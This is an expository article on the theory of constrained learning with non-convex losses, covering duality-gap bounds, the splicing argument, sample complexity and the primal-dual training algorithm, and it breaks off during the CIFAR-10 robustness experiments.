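# Constrained Learning With Non-Convex Losses: the theory of Chamon, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and Ribeiro

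## 2019–2020: learning under requirements, and the first guarantees for convex losses

Constrained learning is the part of machine learning theory that studies models that must do well on average and also meet explicit requirements. A classifier of job applicants may have to treat men and women alike, and an image classifier may have to stay accurate when someone tampers with the pixels. Luiz Chamon, Santiago Paternain, Miguel Calvo-Fullana and Alejandro Ribeiro, who began this work together at the University of Pennsylvania, posted *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* in March 2021, and IEEE Transactions on Information Theory published it in 2023. They replace the constrained problem with an unconstrained one, computed on samples, in which the requirements have adjustable weights. They claim to bound how far the best value of the new problem can be from that of the original, even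 when the losses are non-convex (roughly, not bowl-shaped).

### Learning from samples

Supervised learning starts with a distribution D₀ over pairs (x, y), such as a person's record x and the correct answer y, and a loss ℓ₀(φ(x), y) that measures how badly a model φ does on one pair. The aim is to minimize the average loss over D₀, written E₀[ℓ₀(φ(x), y)]. The model comes from a hypothesis class H, the set of all models that the chosen parametrization can express. For a neural network, H contains one function for every setting θ of the network's parameters.

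D₀ is unknown, so training minimises an average over N samples instead. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which dates to a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant, is a framework for studying when this works. A class is PAC learnable if, for every accuracy ε and failure probability δ, a finite number of samples is enough to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model whose true average loss is within ε of the best in the class. That number may depend on ε and δ but not on the distribution.

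The usual proof uses uniform convergence. Let the sampling error ζ be the largest difference, over all models in H, between a model's average loss on the samples and its true average loss. It has to cover all of H because training uses the samples to choose the model. The trained model's true loss is at most ζ above its sample loss. Its sample loss is no higher than that of the model with the lowest true loss, which is at most ζ above that lowest true loss. So the trained model's true loss is at most 2ζ above the lowest in H. For classifiers, ζ vanishes as N grows if H has a finite VC dimension d, the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way.

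Requirements come in as further averages. The constrained learning problem is

P⋆ = minimum over φ in H of E₀[ℓ₀(φ(x), y)]

subject to Eᵢ[ℓᵢ(φ(x), y)] ≤ cᵢ, for i = 1, …, m.

Each requirement has its own loss ℓᵢ, distribution Dᵢ (again available only through samples) and level cᵢ, which the designer sets. A model is feasible if it meets all m constraints. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) gives two examples. For robustness, D₁ is a distribution of adversarially altered images and ℓ₁ is the ordinary classification loss. For fairness, ℓ₁ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, in this case the predictions for a person's record and for the same record with the gender switched.

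### Penalties, and why direct constraints are hard too

The common practice is to add the constraint violation to the training objective as a penalty with a fixed weight, then train as before. Classical theory still applies, but it only gives guarantees on the weighted sum, which don't ensure that the model meets the requirement. With a weight of 1, a model with an objective of 0.3 and a violation of 0.1 has the same total, 0.4, as a model with an objective of 0.1 and a violation of 0.3.

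Tuning the weight does not always help. Suppose a class contains three models. Model A has objective 0 and constraint loss 1, model B has objective 1 and constraint loss 0, and model C has 0.6 on both. If the level is c = 0.7, B and C are feasible, and C has the lower objective. With weight w on the constraint loss, the totals are w for A, 1 for B and 0.6 + 0.6w for C. C beats A only if w is above 1.5 and beats B only if w is below two thirds, so no weight selects C. With several requirements, Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2020) warn in *The Empirical Duality Gap of Constrained Statistical Learning*, there may be no set of weights whose solution is feasible. They concede that the problem is milder when cross-validation picks both the weights and the levels, though even then a level is easier to interpret than a weight.

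Writing the constraints directly into the training problem removes the weights, but the resulting problem can be hard to solve when the loss is not convex. A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, and a set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its members. In a convex problem, every local minimum is global. A neural network's loss is not convex in θ, although gradient descent often finds good parameters anyway when there are no constraints. Constraints can limit θ to an irregular feasible region, with no straightforward way to project a θ outside the region back into it. Chamon and Ribeiro point out that even finding one feasible θ may be a challenge.

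### The Lagrangian and the dual problem

The way round both difficulties is old optimisation theory. The Lagrangian adds to the objective each constraint's excess over its level, multiplied by a non-negative weight μᵢ, the dual variable:

L(φ, μ) = E₀[ℓ₀(φ(x), y)] + Σᵢ μᵢ (Eᵢ[ℓᵢ(φ(x), y)] − cᵢ).

For a fixed μ this is a penalised objective. The difference is that μ does not stay fixed. Let d(μ) be the smallest value of L(φ, μ) over all models. The dual problem looks for the dual variables that make this smallest value as large as possible:

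D⋆ = maximum over μ ≥ 0 of d(μ).

For a feasible model every excess is zero or negative, so its Lagrangian is no larger than its objective. Hence d(μ) ≤ P⋆ for every μ, and so D⋆ ≤ P⋆. This inequality, called weak duality, always holds. The difference P⋆ − D⋆ is the duality gap, and strong duality means that the gap is zero. Maximising over μ is the easy part for any losses, because d has only one variable per constraint and is concave (its negative is convex), being a minimum of functions that are linear in μ.

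In the three-model class, the Lagrangians are 0.3μ for A, 1 − 0.7μ for B and 0.6 − 0.1μ for C. Their minimum is largest at μ = 1, where it equals 0.3. Since P⋆ is 0.6, the duality gap is 0.3, half of the optimal value. If the designer can randomize, using A 70% of the time and B the rest, the mixture has constraint loss 0.7 and objective 0.3, which closes the gap. Convexity also closes the gap, without randomization, by filling in the segments between models.

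Convex problems have strong duality if some model is strictly feasible, meaning it meets every constraint with a margin ξ > 0 (Slater's condition). The margin also bounds the optimal dual variables. If losses lie between 0 and B, the strictly feasible model has a Lagrangian of at most B − ξ Σᵢ μᵢ. Since D⋆ cannot be negative, the optimal dual variables sum to at most B/ξ. In convex problems, the optimal μᵢ is also the rate at which the best objective would improve if the designer loosened cᵢ.

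### Reinforcement learning, 2019

The group's first theorem in this line was about reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts step by step and collects rewards. Its policy π gives the probabilities of its actions in each state. The constrained problem is to maximise one discounted sum of expected rewards, V₀(π), while keeping others, Vᵢ(π), at or above levels cᵢ. These sums are not concave in π, so textbook results do not guarantee a zero duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is still zero if the rewards are bounded and a strictly feasible policy exists.

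The proof rewrites the problem, which is non-convex in the policy π, as a linear problem in the policy's occupation measure. This measure gives the share of discounted time the agent spends in each state taking each action. Every Vᵢ is linear in it, and by an earlier theorem the set of all occupation measures is convex. Any mixture of two policies' measures is therefore the measure of some third policy, whose values are the same mixture of the first two policies' values.

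Real agents use parametrized policies. If the parametrization can match every policy to within an error ν, the dual value falls short of the true optimum by at most a constant times ν/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100. Paternain and colleagues tested this on a grid with two bridges, where the short route crossed an unsafe bridge that the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. Solving the inner maximisation exactly eliminated the gap, while coarser policies left larger gaps and the coarsest failed to learn a successful route. They also acknowledge that commonly used networks mostly output only the mean of a distribution, sometimes with a variance, and so are not as expressive as the theorem requires.

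Later work shows two further limits of the theorem. First, a zero duality gap means that the primal and dual problems have the same optimal value, but it doesn't guarantee that solving the dual yields an optimal policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) restates the theorem and gives a simple problem whose optimal policy no weighted sum of the rewards induces. Second, the theorem assumes fixed transition probabilities, though the agent need not know them. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example in which a transition probability can lie anywhere in an interval and the agent must plan for the worst case. The duality gap in this example is positive unless the interval is a single point.

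### Supervised learning, 2020

In supervised learning the corresponding change of variable is from parameters to functions. The squared loss (φ(x) − y)² is convex in the prediction φ(x), however crookedly the prediction depends on θ. So the trick is to pose the constrained problem over a large convex set F of functions, such as all continuous ones, where strong duality holds, and then to ask what it costs to search only the hypothesis class H inside F. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues bounded that cost in their conference paper of 2020. Let P⋆ now be the best value over F, and let D̂⋆ be the value of the empirical dual problem, the dual problem computed on samples and over H. With high probability,

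|D̂⋆ − P⋆| ≤ (1 + Σᵢ μᵢ) Mν + V(N).

Here ν is the approximation error, the average distance within which H can match any function in F, and M limits how fast the losses change with the prediction. The dual variables μᵢ belong to the problem over F with slightly tightened levels, so demanding requirements make the bound worse. V(N) is the sampling error, which shrinks like √(log N / N). A bigger network lowers ν but raises the VC dimension, and with it V(N). Strikingly, the bound compares D̂⋆ with P⋆ directly, so it holds even if the optimal value of the constrained training problem in θ is far from both.

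The paper's test used the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict from census-type data whether a person earns more than $50,000. An unconstrained network reached about 83% accuracy and gave the same prediction for either gender on about 96% of test records. With the fairness constraint, that share rose to 99.7%, while accuracy fell by less than 0.1%. The dual variable, which measures how sensitive the objective is to the constraint, settled near 0.65, so doubling the permitted divergence of 0.001 would have improved the objective by at most about 0.00065.

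Chamon and Ribeiro then built a theory of learnability on this base. They call a class PACC learnable (the extra C is for "constrained") if, for every ε and δ and all distributions, finitely many samples from each are enough to find, with probability 1 − δ, a model with

E₀[ℓ₀(φ(x), y)] ≤ P⋆ + ε and Eᵢ[ℓᵢ(φ(x), y)] ≤ cᵢ + ε for every i.

The first condition is one-sided, so a model's objective value may fall below P⋆. This can happen because the model may violate the constraints by up to ε. The definition also allows pointwise constraints, which must hold for almost every pair and not just on average. The learned model may violate such a constraint on a set of probability at most ε. Pointwise constraints matter for fairness because an average can look fine while a few people are treated very differently.

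Their first theorem states that, for bounded losses, a class is PACC learnable exactly when it is PAC learnable, with a sample size from each distribution of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε². Halving ε therefore requires four times the data, as it does without constraints. One direction is trivial, since a constrained learner also covers the unconstrained case. To prove the other, they minimise the sample loss subject to the constraints on the samples. Near-feasibility follows immediately from uniform convergence. They treat near-optimality as equally immediate, but that step is not justified. The classical argument compares the trained model with the truly best one, but the truly best model may slightly violate a constraint on the samples, which excludes it from the comparison. A later counterexample shows that this step fails. The conference's referees did not catch the error, and NeurIPS's meta-review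 (2020) called the theory "technically correct".

The second theorem is the one with practical consequences, because it concerns the empirical dual problem. Near-PACC learnability is the same as PACC learnability except that the objective may exceed P⋆ by a further fixed amount ε₀, which more data does not remove. The theorem assumes that:

- all the losses are bounded, convex in the prediction and limited by M in how fast they change, and ℓ₀ is strongly convex (curved everywhere by at least some fixed amount);
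- F is convex, and H is PAC learnable and comes within ν of every function in F, at every input;
- some model in H is strictly feasible even after tightening every level by Mν, and every dataset admits a strictly feasible model too.

Then the empirical dual problem is a near-PACC learner with ε₀ equal to Mν times one plus the total size of the dual variables. The appendix proves this in three steps. Replacing the problem over F with its dual introduces no error, because of convexity. Restricting the dual to H adds an error of ε₀. Replacing true averages with sample averages adds an error of ε, which the classical bounds cover because the inner problem is now unconstrained.

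A NeurIPS reviewer of *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020) objected that its bound depends on unknown optimal dual variables, so one cannot work out how many samples to collect. The objection is partly right, because ε₀ does depend on these variables, and Chamon and Ribeiro say that the standard estimates of their size are often too loose to be informative. But the sample size for a given ε does not depend on them, so a user can know how much data is enough without knowing how good the result will be.

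The theorem's feasibility claim needs more caution. According to the appendix, a violated constraint would make its dual variable grow without limit and drive the dual value to infinity, which strict feasibility rules out. But in the three-model class the dual value is a finite 0.3, and at μ = 1 the infeasible model A is one of the two minimisers. In *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024) accept that dual algorithms of this kind converge in value but "cannot guarantee that their outcome is feasible".

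In the experiments on the Adult dataset, an unconstrained network changed its prediction for about 8% of test records when the gender was switched, and a pointwise constraint reduced this to about 0.1%. The pointwise constraint gave each training record its own dual variable. About 96% of these ended at zero, and the records with the largest values were disproportionately those of non-white, married and foreign-born people. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, average constraints cut the share of predictions that flipped with gender from 21.4% to zero, while accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.9%. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, an unconstrained classifier scored 93.5% on clean images and zero under a mild attack. With a robustness constraint, it scored 88% on clean images and 85% under the same attack, but an attack twice as strong reduced its accuracy to 9%. These runs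 updated the dual variables once per pass through the data without first solving the inner problem. The paper's convergence theorem does not cover this shortcut, so the results are evidence for the method more than for the theorem.

The 2020 results on the dual problem require convex losses, which is a serious limitation for fairness. Many requirements are rate constraints, which limit how often something happens, such as a positive prediction within a group. The loss behind a rate is far from convex because it jumps from 0 to 1 as the prediction crosses a threshold. Chamon and Ribeiro closed their paper by saying that they expected an extension to non-convex losses, based on recent strong-duality results for certain non-convex problems over functions.

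## 2021–2023: the duality-gap bound for non-convex losses

Chamon, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and Ribeiro motivate the dual problem with an example in which the obvious method, enforcing the constraints on the samples, fails at every sample size. The hypothesis class contains two linear models, one with parameters θ = (1, 1) and true objective 1/16, the other with θ = (1, 0) and true objective 1/8. Both meet the requirements θ₁ ≥ 1 and θ₂ ≤ 1, so P⋆ = 1/16.

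The learner never sees the requirements in this form, because they are averages over unknown distributions. On the samples they become

θ₁ ≥ 1 + τ̄θ₂ and θ₂ ≤ 1 + τ̄θ₁,

where τ̄ is the average of N random numbers, each uniform between −1/2 and 1/2. If τ̄ is positive, the model (1, 1) violates the first inequality, because 1 is less than 1 + τ̄. If τ̄ is negative, it violates the second. The model (1, 0) satisfies both in either case. Since τ̄ equals zero with probability zero, the learner almost surely picks (1, 0), with a loss of 1/8. More data makes τ̄ smaller (with a million samples it is typically around 0.0003), but any value other than zero excludes the better model. The lasting error is 1/8 − 1/16 = 1/16. The paper prints it as ε₀ = 3/8, which does not follow from its own figures.

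A class of two models is PAC learnable, so the example contradicts the 2020 theorem of Chamon and Ribeiro that imposing the constraints on the samples is enough. A simple repair is to loosen every sample constraint by the sampling error ζ. The model that is optimal under the true distribution then satisfies the loosened constraints with high probability. The selected model's objective is at most 2ζ above P⋆, and it violates each constraint by at most 2ζ. This satisfies the 2020 definition of PACC learnability, which is one-sided.

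The 2021 definition is stricter because it requires the objective to lie within ε of P⋆ on both sides. Loosening the constraints may admit a model that the original constraints exclude and whose objective is far below P⋆. Without convexity, there is no general limit on how far below it can be. Tight estimates of how much loosening the samples require are also rarely possible.

The theory also no longer requires the losses to be convex or ℓ₀ to be strongly convex. P⋆ is again the best value within the hypothesis class H, whereas the 2020 result on the dual problem compared H with a larger space of functions. The theory no longer covers pointwise constraints. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) returns to them, but has only a partial result for non-convex losses. Its bound contains an error term that the analysis does not control, although a user can compute it after training.

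### The assumptions and the theorem

Theorem 1 bounds the distance between P⋆ and D̂⋆, the value of the empirical dual problem. All losses lie between 0 and B, and there are four assumptions:

- Assumption 1: the losses are M-Lipschitz, meaning that a change of t in the prediction changes a loss by at most Mt.
- Assumption 2: for each i, with probability 1 − δ, the sampling error of ℓᵢ over H is at most ζᵢ, which shrinks as the number of samples Nᵢ grows.
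- Assumption 3: for every function in H̄ there is a model in H whose predictions differ from it by at most ν on average, under each distribution Dᵢ. Here H̄ is the closed convex hull of H, which consists of all weighted averages of models in H and the limits of such averages.
- Assumption 4: some model in H meets every constraint with a margin of Mν + ξ, and some model meets every constraint on the samples with a margin of ξ, where ξ > 0.

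Rate constraints do not directly satisfy Assumption 1, because they use a loss that jumps from 0 to 1, which is not M-Lipschitz for any M. A smooth approximation satisfies the assumption, but M grows as the approximation gets steeper.

Assumption 4 excludes constraints that cannot be met with a margin. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) points out that equality constraints invalidate the existing guarantees for this reason. The two-model example also fails the assumption, since θ₁ = 1 in both models and neither has any margin on θ₁ ≥ 1. Solving the dual problem would not help there, because whenever τ̄ is positive, a large enough weight on the first constraint raises the dual value to 1/8, the same wrong answer as before. So the example is good evidence against enforcing constraints on samples, but the new theorem does not solve it.

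If the losses are convex, the four assumptions suffice. If they are not, the theorem also requires that there are finitely many labels y, that the inputs with each label have a non-atomic distribution (no single input has positive probability), and that H̄ is decomposable. A set of functions is decomposable if it contains every splice of its members, where a splice uses one function on some inputs and another on the rest. Then, with probability at least 1 − (3m + 2)δ,

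|P⋆ − D̂⋆| ≤ (1 + Δ)(Mν + ζ̄),

and at the optimal dual variables some minimiser of the empirical Lagrangian satisfies

Eᵢ[ℓᵢ(φ(x), y)] ≤ cᵢ + ζᵢ for every i.

In the first inequality, ζ̄ is the largest of the ζᵢ, and Δ is the largest sum of optimal dual variables among the proof's three dual problems: the true problem over H, the problem on samples, and a problem over H̄ with every constraint level tightened by Mν. The argument that bounded the dual variables in the convex case does not use convexity, so Δ is at most B/ξ. The factor 3m + 2 counts every use of Assumption 2 in the proof, but it could be reduced to m + 1 because one uniform bound per distribution covers all the uses.

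Suppose M = 1, ν = 0.01, ζ̄ = 0.02 and Δ = 5. The bound is then 6 × 0.03 = 0.18, which is large for losses between 0 and 1. More data can remove the 0.12 that comes from ζ̄, but not the 0.06 that comes from ν, which is why the result is only near-PACC. A user who does not know Δ must use B/ξ instead. With B = 1 and a margin of ξ = 0.05, B/ξ is 20, and the bound rises to 0.63.

The guarantee on the constraints contains neither ν nor Δ, so a crude model class or a demanding requirement weakens only the guarantee on the objective. The paper presents this as giving requirements priority over the objective. However, the guarantee on the constraints is the more doubtful of the two, because its proof fails when several models tie for the minimum. The guarantee on the objective applies to the number D̂⋆, not to the objective of any particular trained model.

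### Closing the gap by splicing

The proof begins with the functional problem, which has the same objective and constraints as the original problem but is optimized over all of H̄. Its duality gap is zero even for non-convex losses.

Suppose there are three models, each with losses that don't vary across inputs. Model A has objective 0 and constraint losses (0.5, 0.1). Model B has objective 0 and constraint losses (0.1, 0.5). Model C has objective 1 and constraint losses (0.1, 0.1). Each constraint loss must be at most 0.3. A violates the first constraint and B the second, so only C is feasible and P⋆ = 1. With dual variables μ₁ and μ₂, the Lagrangian is 0.2(μ₁ − μ₂) for A and 0.2(μ₂ − μ₁) for B. These are negatives of each other, so at least one is always zero or negative, and the dual value cannot exceed 0. It reaches 0 when both dual variables are zero, so the duality gap is 1.

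A spliced model uses A on half of the inputs and B on the other half. It has objective 0 and constraint losses (0.3, 0.3), so it is feasible. If the class contains this model, the best value is 0 and the duality gap closes. Randomizing between A and B would give the same averages, but the spliced model is a single deterministic model.

Real losses vary from input to input, and each constraint can have its own distribution. A useful "half" of the inputs must therefore account simultaneously for half of A's average objective and half of its average loss on every constraint, and the same for B. Lyapunov's convexity theorem guarantees that such a set exists. It applies to vector measures, which assign to each set of inputs a finite list of numbers that add up over disjoint sets. If the measure is non-atomic, the lists it can produce form a convex set. This convex set includes the list of zeros,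 produced by the empty set, and the list of totals, produced by the whole input space. So for every λ between 0 and 1, there is a set T that produces exactly λ times every total.

To apply this to any two functions φ and φ′ in H̄, the paper builds a measure with 2|Y|(m + 1) entries, where |Y| is the number of labels. Each entry is the loss that one of the two functions incurs on a set of inputs, for one label and for either the objective or one of the constraints. With ten labels and two constraints there are 60 entries, and T divides all 60 in the same proportion. The splice φ_λ, which equals φ on T and φ′ elsewhere, then satisfies

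Eᵢ[ℓᵢ(φ_λ(x), y)] = λEᵢ[ℓᵢ(φ(x), y)] + (1 − λ)Eᵢ[ℓᵢ(φ′(x), y)]

for the objective and for every constraint. Because H̄ is decomposable, φ_λ belongs to it. Nothing here depends on the shape of the losses, which may even jump, so this step does cover rate constraints.

The result depends on the distribution. If one input had all the probability, no set of inputs could have probability one half, and the gap in the example would remain 1. Data about people can come close to this when records have only a few coarse categories, because many people then have identical records, which a model has to treat alike.

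The argument predates 2021. Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis (2022), in *Strong Duality in Risk-Constrained Nonconvex Functional Programming*, trace its modern use to a 2008 paper by Luo and Zhang on managing wireless spectrum, and say that Ribeiro and Georgios Giannakis then developed it further. They write that a non-atomic distribution "patches the holes" in the set of values a problem can achieve.

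Once the holes are gone, ordinary convex geometry does the rest. Let C be the set of all points (s₀, s₁, …, s_m) for which some function in H̄ has an objective of at most s₀ and constraint losses of at most s₁, …, s_m. Splicing makes C convex. Let P̃⋆ be the best value of the functional problem. The point (P̃⋆, c₁, …, c_m) cannot lie in the interior of C, since otherwise some function would achieve a lower objective at the same levels. So there is a hyperplane through this point with all of C on one side. In symbols, there are weights μ₀, …, μ_m, not all zero, such that

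μ₀s₀ + Σᵢ μᵢsᵢ ≥ μ₀P̃⋆ + Σᵢ μᵢcᵢ for every point of C.

The weights cannot be negative, because C extends upwards without limit and a negative weight would break the inequality. μ₀ also cannot be zero, because the strictly feasible model, whose losses are all below the levels, would then break the inequality. Dividing by μ₀ turns the weights into dual variables, and the Lagrangian at these dual variables is then at least P̃⋆ for every function in H̄. The dual value is therefore at least P̃⋆. By weak duality it is also at most P̃⋆, so the two are equal.

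Regression is harder because y can take infinitely many values. The vector measure would need infinitely many entries, and Lyapunov's theorem can fail for such measures. The paper cuts the range of y into short intervals and treats each as a label, which gives a splice that is correct up to an error ε. It then lets the intervals shrink. This requires assuming that the losses, weighted by the density of the inputs, change smoothly with y.

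That assumption looks unnecessary. A splice depends only on x, so one can average each loss over y before applying Lyapunov's theorem. The measure then has 2(m + 1) entries, however many values y takes, and only the marginal distribution of x under each Dᵢ needs to be non-atomic. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, state the condition in this simpler form.

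### From functions to models, and from averages to samples

Nobody can search all of H̄, so the next step returns to H. Let D⋆ be the dual value over H, still with true averages. Weak duality gives D⋆ ≤ P⋆. For the other direction, the paper tightens every constraint level in the functional problem by Mν. Let S be the sum of the optimal dual variables of this tightened problem. By Assumption 3, some model in H is within ν of the tightened problem's solution, so each of its losses is at most Mν higher than the solution's. This model therefore meets the original constraints, so P⋆ is at most Mν above the tightened optimum.

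The tightened problem has no duality gap, so its optimum equals its dual value. Returning to the original levels lowers the Lagrangian by MνS, and searching H instead of the larger H̄ can only raise its minimum. D⋆ is therefore at most MνS below the tightened optimum. Together, the two comparisons give

P⋆ − (1 + S)Mν ≤ D⋆ ≤ P⋆.

The difficulty of the three-model example reappears in the approximation error, ν. If H contains only A, B and C, its duality gap is still 1, even though a splice would close it. A class rich enough to imitate the splice helps, and ν measures how closely it can do so.

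The last step replaces true averages with sample averages. For fixed dual variables, the two Lagrangians differ by at most ζ₀ + Σᵢ μᵢζᵢ for all models at once, so their minimum values differ by at most the same amount. Applying this bound at the optimal dual variables of both problems gives |D⋆ − D̂⋆| ≤ (1 + Δ)ζ̄, and adding the approximation gap completes the proof.

The steps only work in this order. If sampling came first, sample averages would have to approximate true averages for every function in H̄, which typically has infinite VC dimension. A finite sample also consists entirely of atoms, so Lyapunov's theorem would not apply. If the restriction to H came first, the problem would be non-convex and splicing would not be available, so the duality gap might not be zero.

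### Sample size, richness and difficulty

As in the 2020 bound, a richer class lowers the approximation error but raises the sampling error. Both errors are now multiplied by 1 + Δ, which reflects the difficulty of the requirements. In the 2020 bound, that difficulty multiplied only the approximation error. With little data, it therefore makes sense to use a simpler model and loosen the constraints. Duality also requires a decomposable H̄, which is in tension with keeping the class small to reduce sampling error.

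Unlike in PAC learning, the number of samples needed to bring D̂⋆ within a given distance of P⋆ depends on Δ, and hence on the margin ξ, which is a property of the unknown distributions. Rahimi and colleagues argue that such guarantees are therefore not distribution-free, even when they are presented as if they were.

For a class with VC dimension d, the paper gives the sampling error as

ζ = B √( (1 + log(4(2N)^d / δ)) / N ).

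With d = 10, B = 1 and δ = 0.01, ζ is about 0.036 for 100,000 samples and 0.29 for 1,000. The difference matters for fairness constraints, which often apply to one group and use only that group's records. If the constraint level is 0.3 and the group has 1,000 records, a model whose average loss on those records is exactly 0.3 may have a true loss as high as 0.59. Reducing ζ to 0.1 would require about 10,700 records from the group. The groups a constraint is meant to protect are often minorities in the data, so the guarantee is weakest for them.

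A small group also weakens the guarantee on the objective, because ζ̄ is the largest of all the sampling errors. With Δ = 5 and Mν = 0.01 as before, one group of 1,000 samples raises the bound from about 0.28, its value if every distribution had 100,000 samples, to about 1.8, which is useless for losses between 0 and 1. The proof contains a tighter version of the bound, in which the term ζ₀ + Σᵢ μᵢζᵢ weights each group's sampling error by its own dual variable, so a small group whose constraint is easy to meet adds little.

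The formula gives no useful bound for large networks. A network with a VC dimension of a million, trained on 100,000 samples, has a ζ of about 11, although no loss can exceed 1. Reducing ζ to 0.1 would take more than two billion samples. The paper also allows a bound based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels. This bound can be much smaller when the weights are small, but it is also vacuous for a network that can memorise random labels, because the complexity is then close to its maximum. Unconstrained learning theory has the same limitation, and large networks often generalise far better than such bounds suggest. For these models, Theorem 1 explains which errors matter and how they combine, but users have to check on fresh data whether a constraint holds.

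## 2021–2023: the training algorithm and its tests on robustness and fairness

Theorem 1 bounds how far the value of the empirical dual problem can be from P⋆, but it gives no method for solving that problem. The method in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, Algorithm 1, starts with every dual variable at zero and repeats three steps:

1. Hold the dual variables fixed and find a model whose Lagrangian, computed on the samples, is within ρ of the smallest possible value.
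2. Measure each constraint's excess, which is the model's average loss on the samples minus the level cᵢ.
3. Add η times the excess to that constraint's dual variable, where η is a small step size. If the result is negative, set it to zero.

A violated constraint therefore gets more weight in the next round, and a constraint with room to spare gets less.

Step 1 is ordinary training. For fixed dual variables, the Lagrangian is a penalised objective with no restriction on θ, so gradient descent applies to it as to any other loss for the same network. Steps 2 and 3 perform ascent on the dual function d(μ), which is concave, so every local maximum is global. Finding the update direction takes almost no computation, because the excesses of the minimising model are the slopes of its Lagrangian in μ, and therefore also slopes of d.

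The three-model class from the discussion of duality gaps shows what the algorithm does when there is a gap. Model A has objective 0 and constraint loss 1, B has 1 and 0, C has 0.6 on both, and the constraint level is 0.7. The algorithm begins with A, whose constraint loss is 0.3 above the level, so with η = 0.1 the dual variable rises by 0.03 per step. Once the dual variable passes 1, B has the lowest Lagrangian. B's constraint loss is 0.7 below the level, so each step that selects B lowers the dual variable by 0.07. From then on the algorithm switches between the two, selecting A about 70% of the time. The dual value stays close to its maximum of 0.3, but the algorithm never selects C, the best feasible model.

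### Theorem 2: convergence in value

Let U₀ be the smallest sum of squares of any optimal set of dual variables. Theorem 2 requires a step size η of at most 2ζ̄/(mB²) and a number of steps

T = U₀/(2ηMν) + 1, with the fraction rounded up.

With the same probability as in Theorem 1, the final value L̂ of the Lagrangian then satisfies

|P⋆ − L̂| ≤ ρ + (2 + Δ)(Mν + ζ̄).

The proof tracks the squared distance between the current dual variables and the nearest optimal ones. While the dual value is below its optimum by more than ρ + ηmB²/2 + Mν, every step reduces this squared distance by at least 2ηMν. The squared distance starts at U₀ and cannot fall below zero, so there can be at most U₀/(2ηMν) such steps. This proves that a good enough pair of model and dual variables appears by step T, but not that the pair at step T is good enough. A user can instead keep the pair with the highest Lagrangian,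 which is good enough because no pair's Lagrangian exceeds the optimal dual value by more than ρ.

With two constraints, losses between 0 and 1, ζ̄ = 0.02, Mν = 0.01 and U₀ = 4, the largest permitted step size is 0.04/2 = 0.02, and the number of steps is 4/(2 × 0.02 × 0.01) + 1 = 10,001, each a complete training run. The optimal dual variables sum to at least 2, so the error bound is no smaller than 4 × 0.03 = 0.12, plus ρ. Solving the dual problem more precisely would help little, since the sampling and approximation errors would remain. Users rarely know M, ν or ζ̄, and the paper acknowledges that in practice they choose η and T by trial and error.

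Theorem 2 bounds how far the Lagrangian's value is from the dual optimum, but it doesn't guarantee that the model satisfies the constraint. In the three-model class, the algorithm can stop at A, which violates the constraint by 0.3, even though the Lagrangian's value is almost exactly the dual optimum.

### Theorem 3: a model drawn at random

Theorem 3 does concern models, but only on average over the whole run. Suppose the user draws one of the T models uniformly at random. Its expected loss on each constraint is then at most

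cᵢ + ζᵢ + 2C/(ηT),

where C is a constant that limits the size of the dual variables. With the step size of Theorem 2, its expected objective is at most P⋆ + ρ + (2 + Δ)(Mν + ζ̄).

The bound on the constraints follows from how the dual variable is updated. Each step adds η times the excess to the dual variable, and resetting a negative value to zero can only raise it. The final dual variable is therefore at least η times the sum of the excesses, so the average excess is at most the final dual variable divided by ηT. In the three-model class, with η = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the dual variable ends near 1 and the average excess is about 0.01. This argument does not require smooth or convex losses.

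But the user has to keep all the models, 10,001 of them in the case above. Elenter and colleagues call this "impractical in virtually any modern applications".

Randomised solutions were already common in fair classification. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) optimises over probability distributions on classifiers from the start. Error rates and fairness measures are linear in the distribution, so there is no duality gap, whatever form the classifiers take. The algorithm alternates between raising the weights on violated constraints and running a standard classification program that accepts a different penalty for each error. It returns the average of all the classifiers it has found.

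*Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) then showed how to shrink such a mixture. The method records the objective and constraint losses of all T models and solves a linear program for the best mixing probabilities. With m constraints, some optimal solution uses at most m + 1 models. The same program would work on the output of Algorithm 1. In the three-model class, it would keep A and B, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. For a problem with four constraints, it would keep at most five networks. This solves most of the storage problem after training, but the decisions are still random, so two people with identical records can get different answers.

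*Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* argues that optimising over distributions is unnecessary because the problem over functions already has no duality gap. This is right for the optimal value but less convincing for models, because the paper's only guarantee on the constraints, apart from the doubtful feasibility claim in Theorem 1, is also for a random draw.

The experiments update the dual variables once per epoch (one pass through the training data), a shortcut Chamon and Ribeiro also took in 2020, instead of using 10,001 training runs and random draws. They also replace the plain update in step 3 with Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. Theorems 2 and 3 no longer apply to this procedure, as the paper acknowledges for the single update per epoch.

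### Robustness on CIFAR-10

The test used ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, alters an image step by step to raise the model's loss, changing no pixel by more than a fraction ε of its range. With ordinary training, the network classified 85.4% of clean test images correctly, but fewer than 15% under attack with ε = 0.01.

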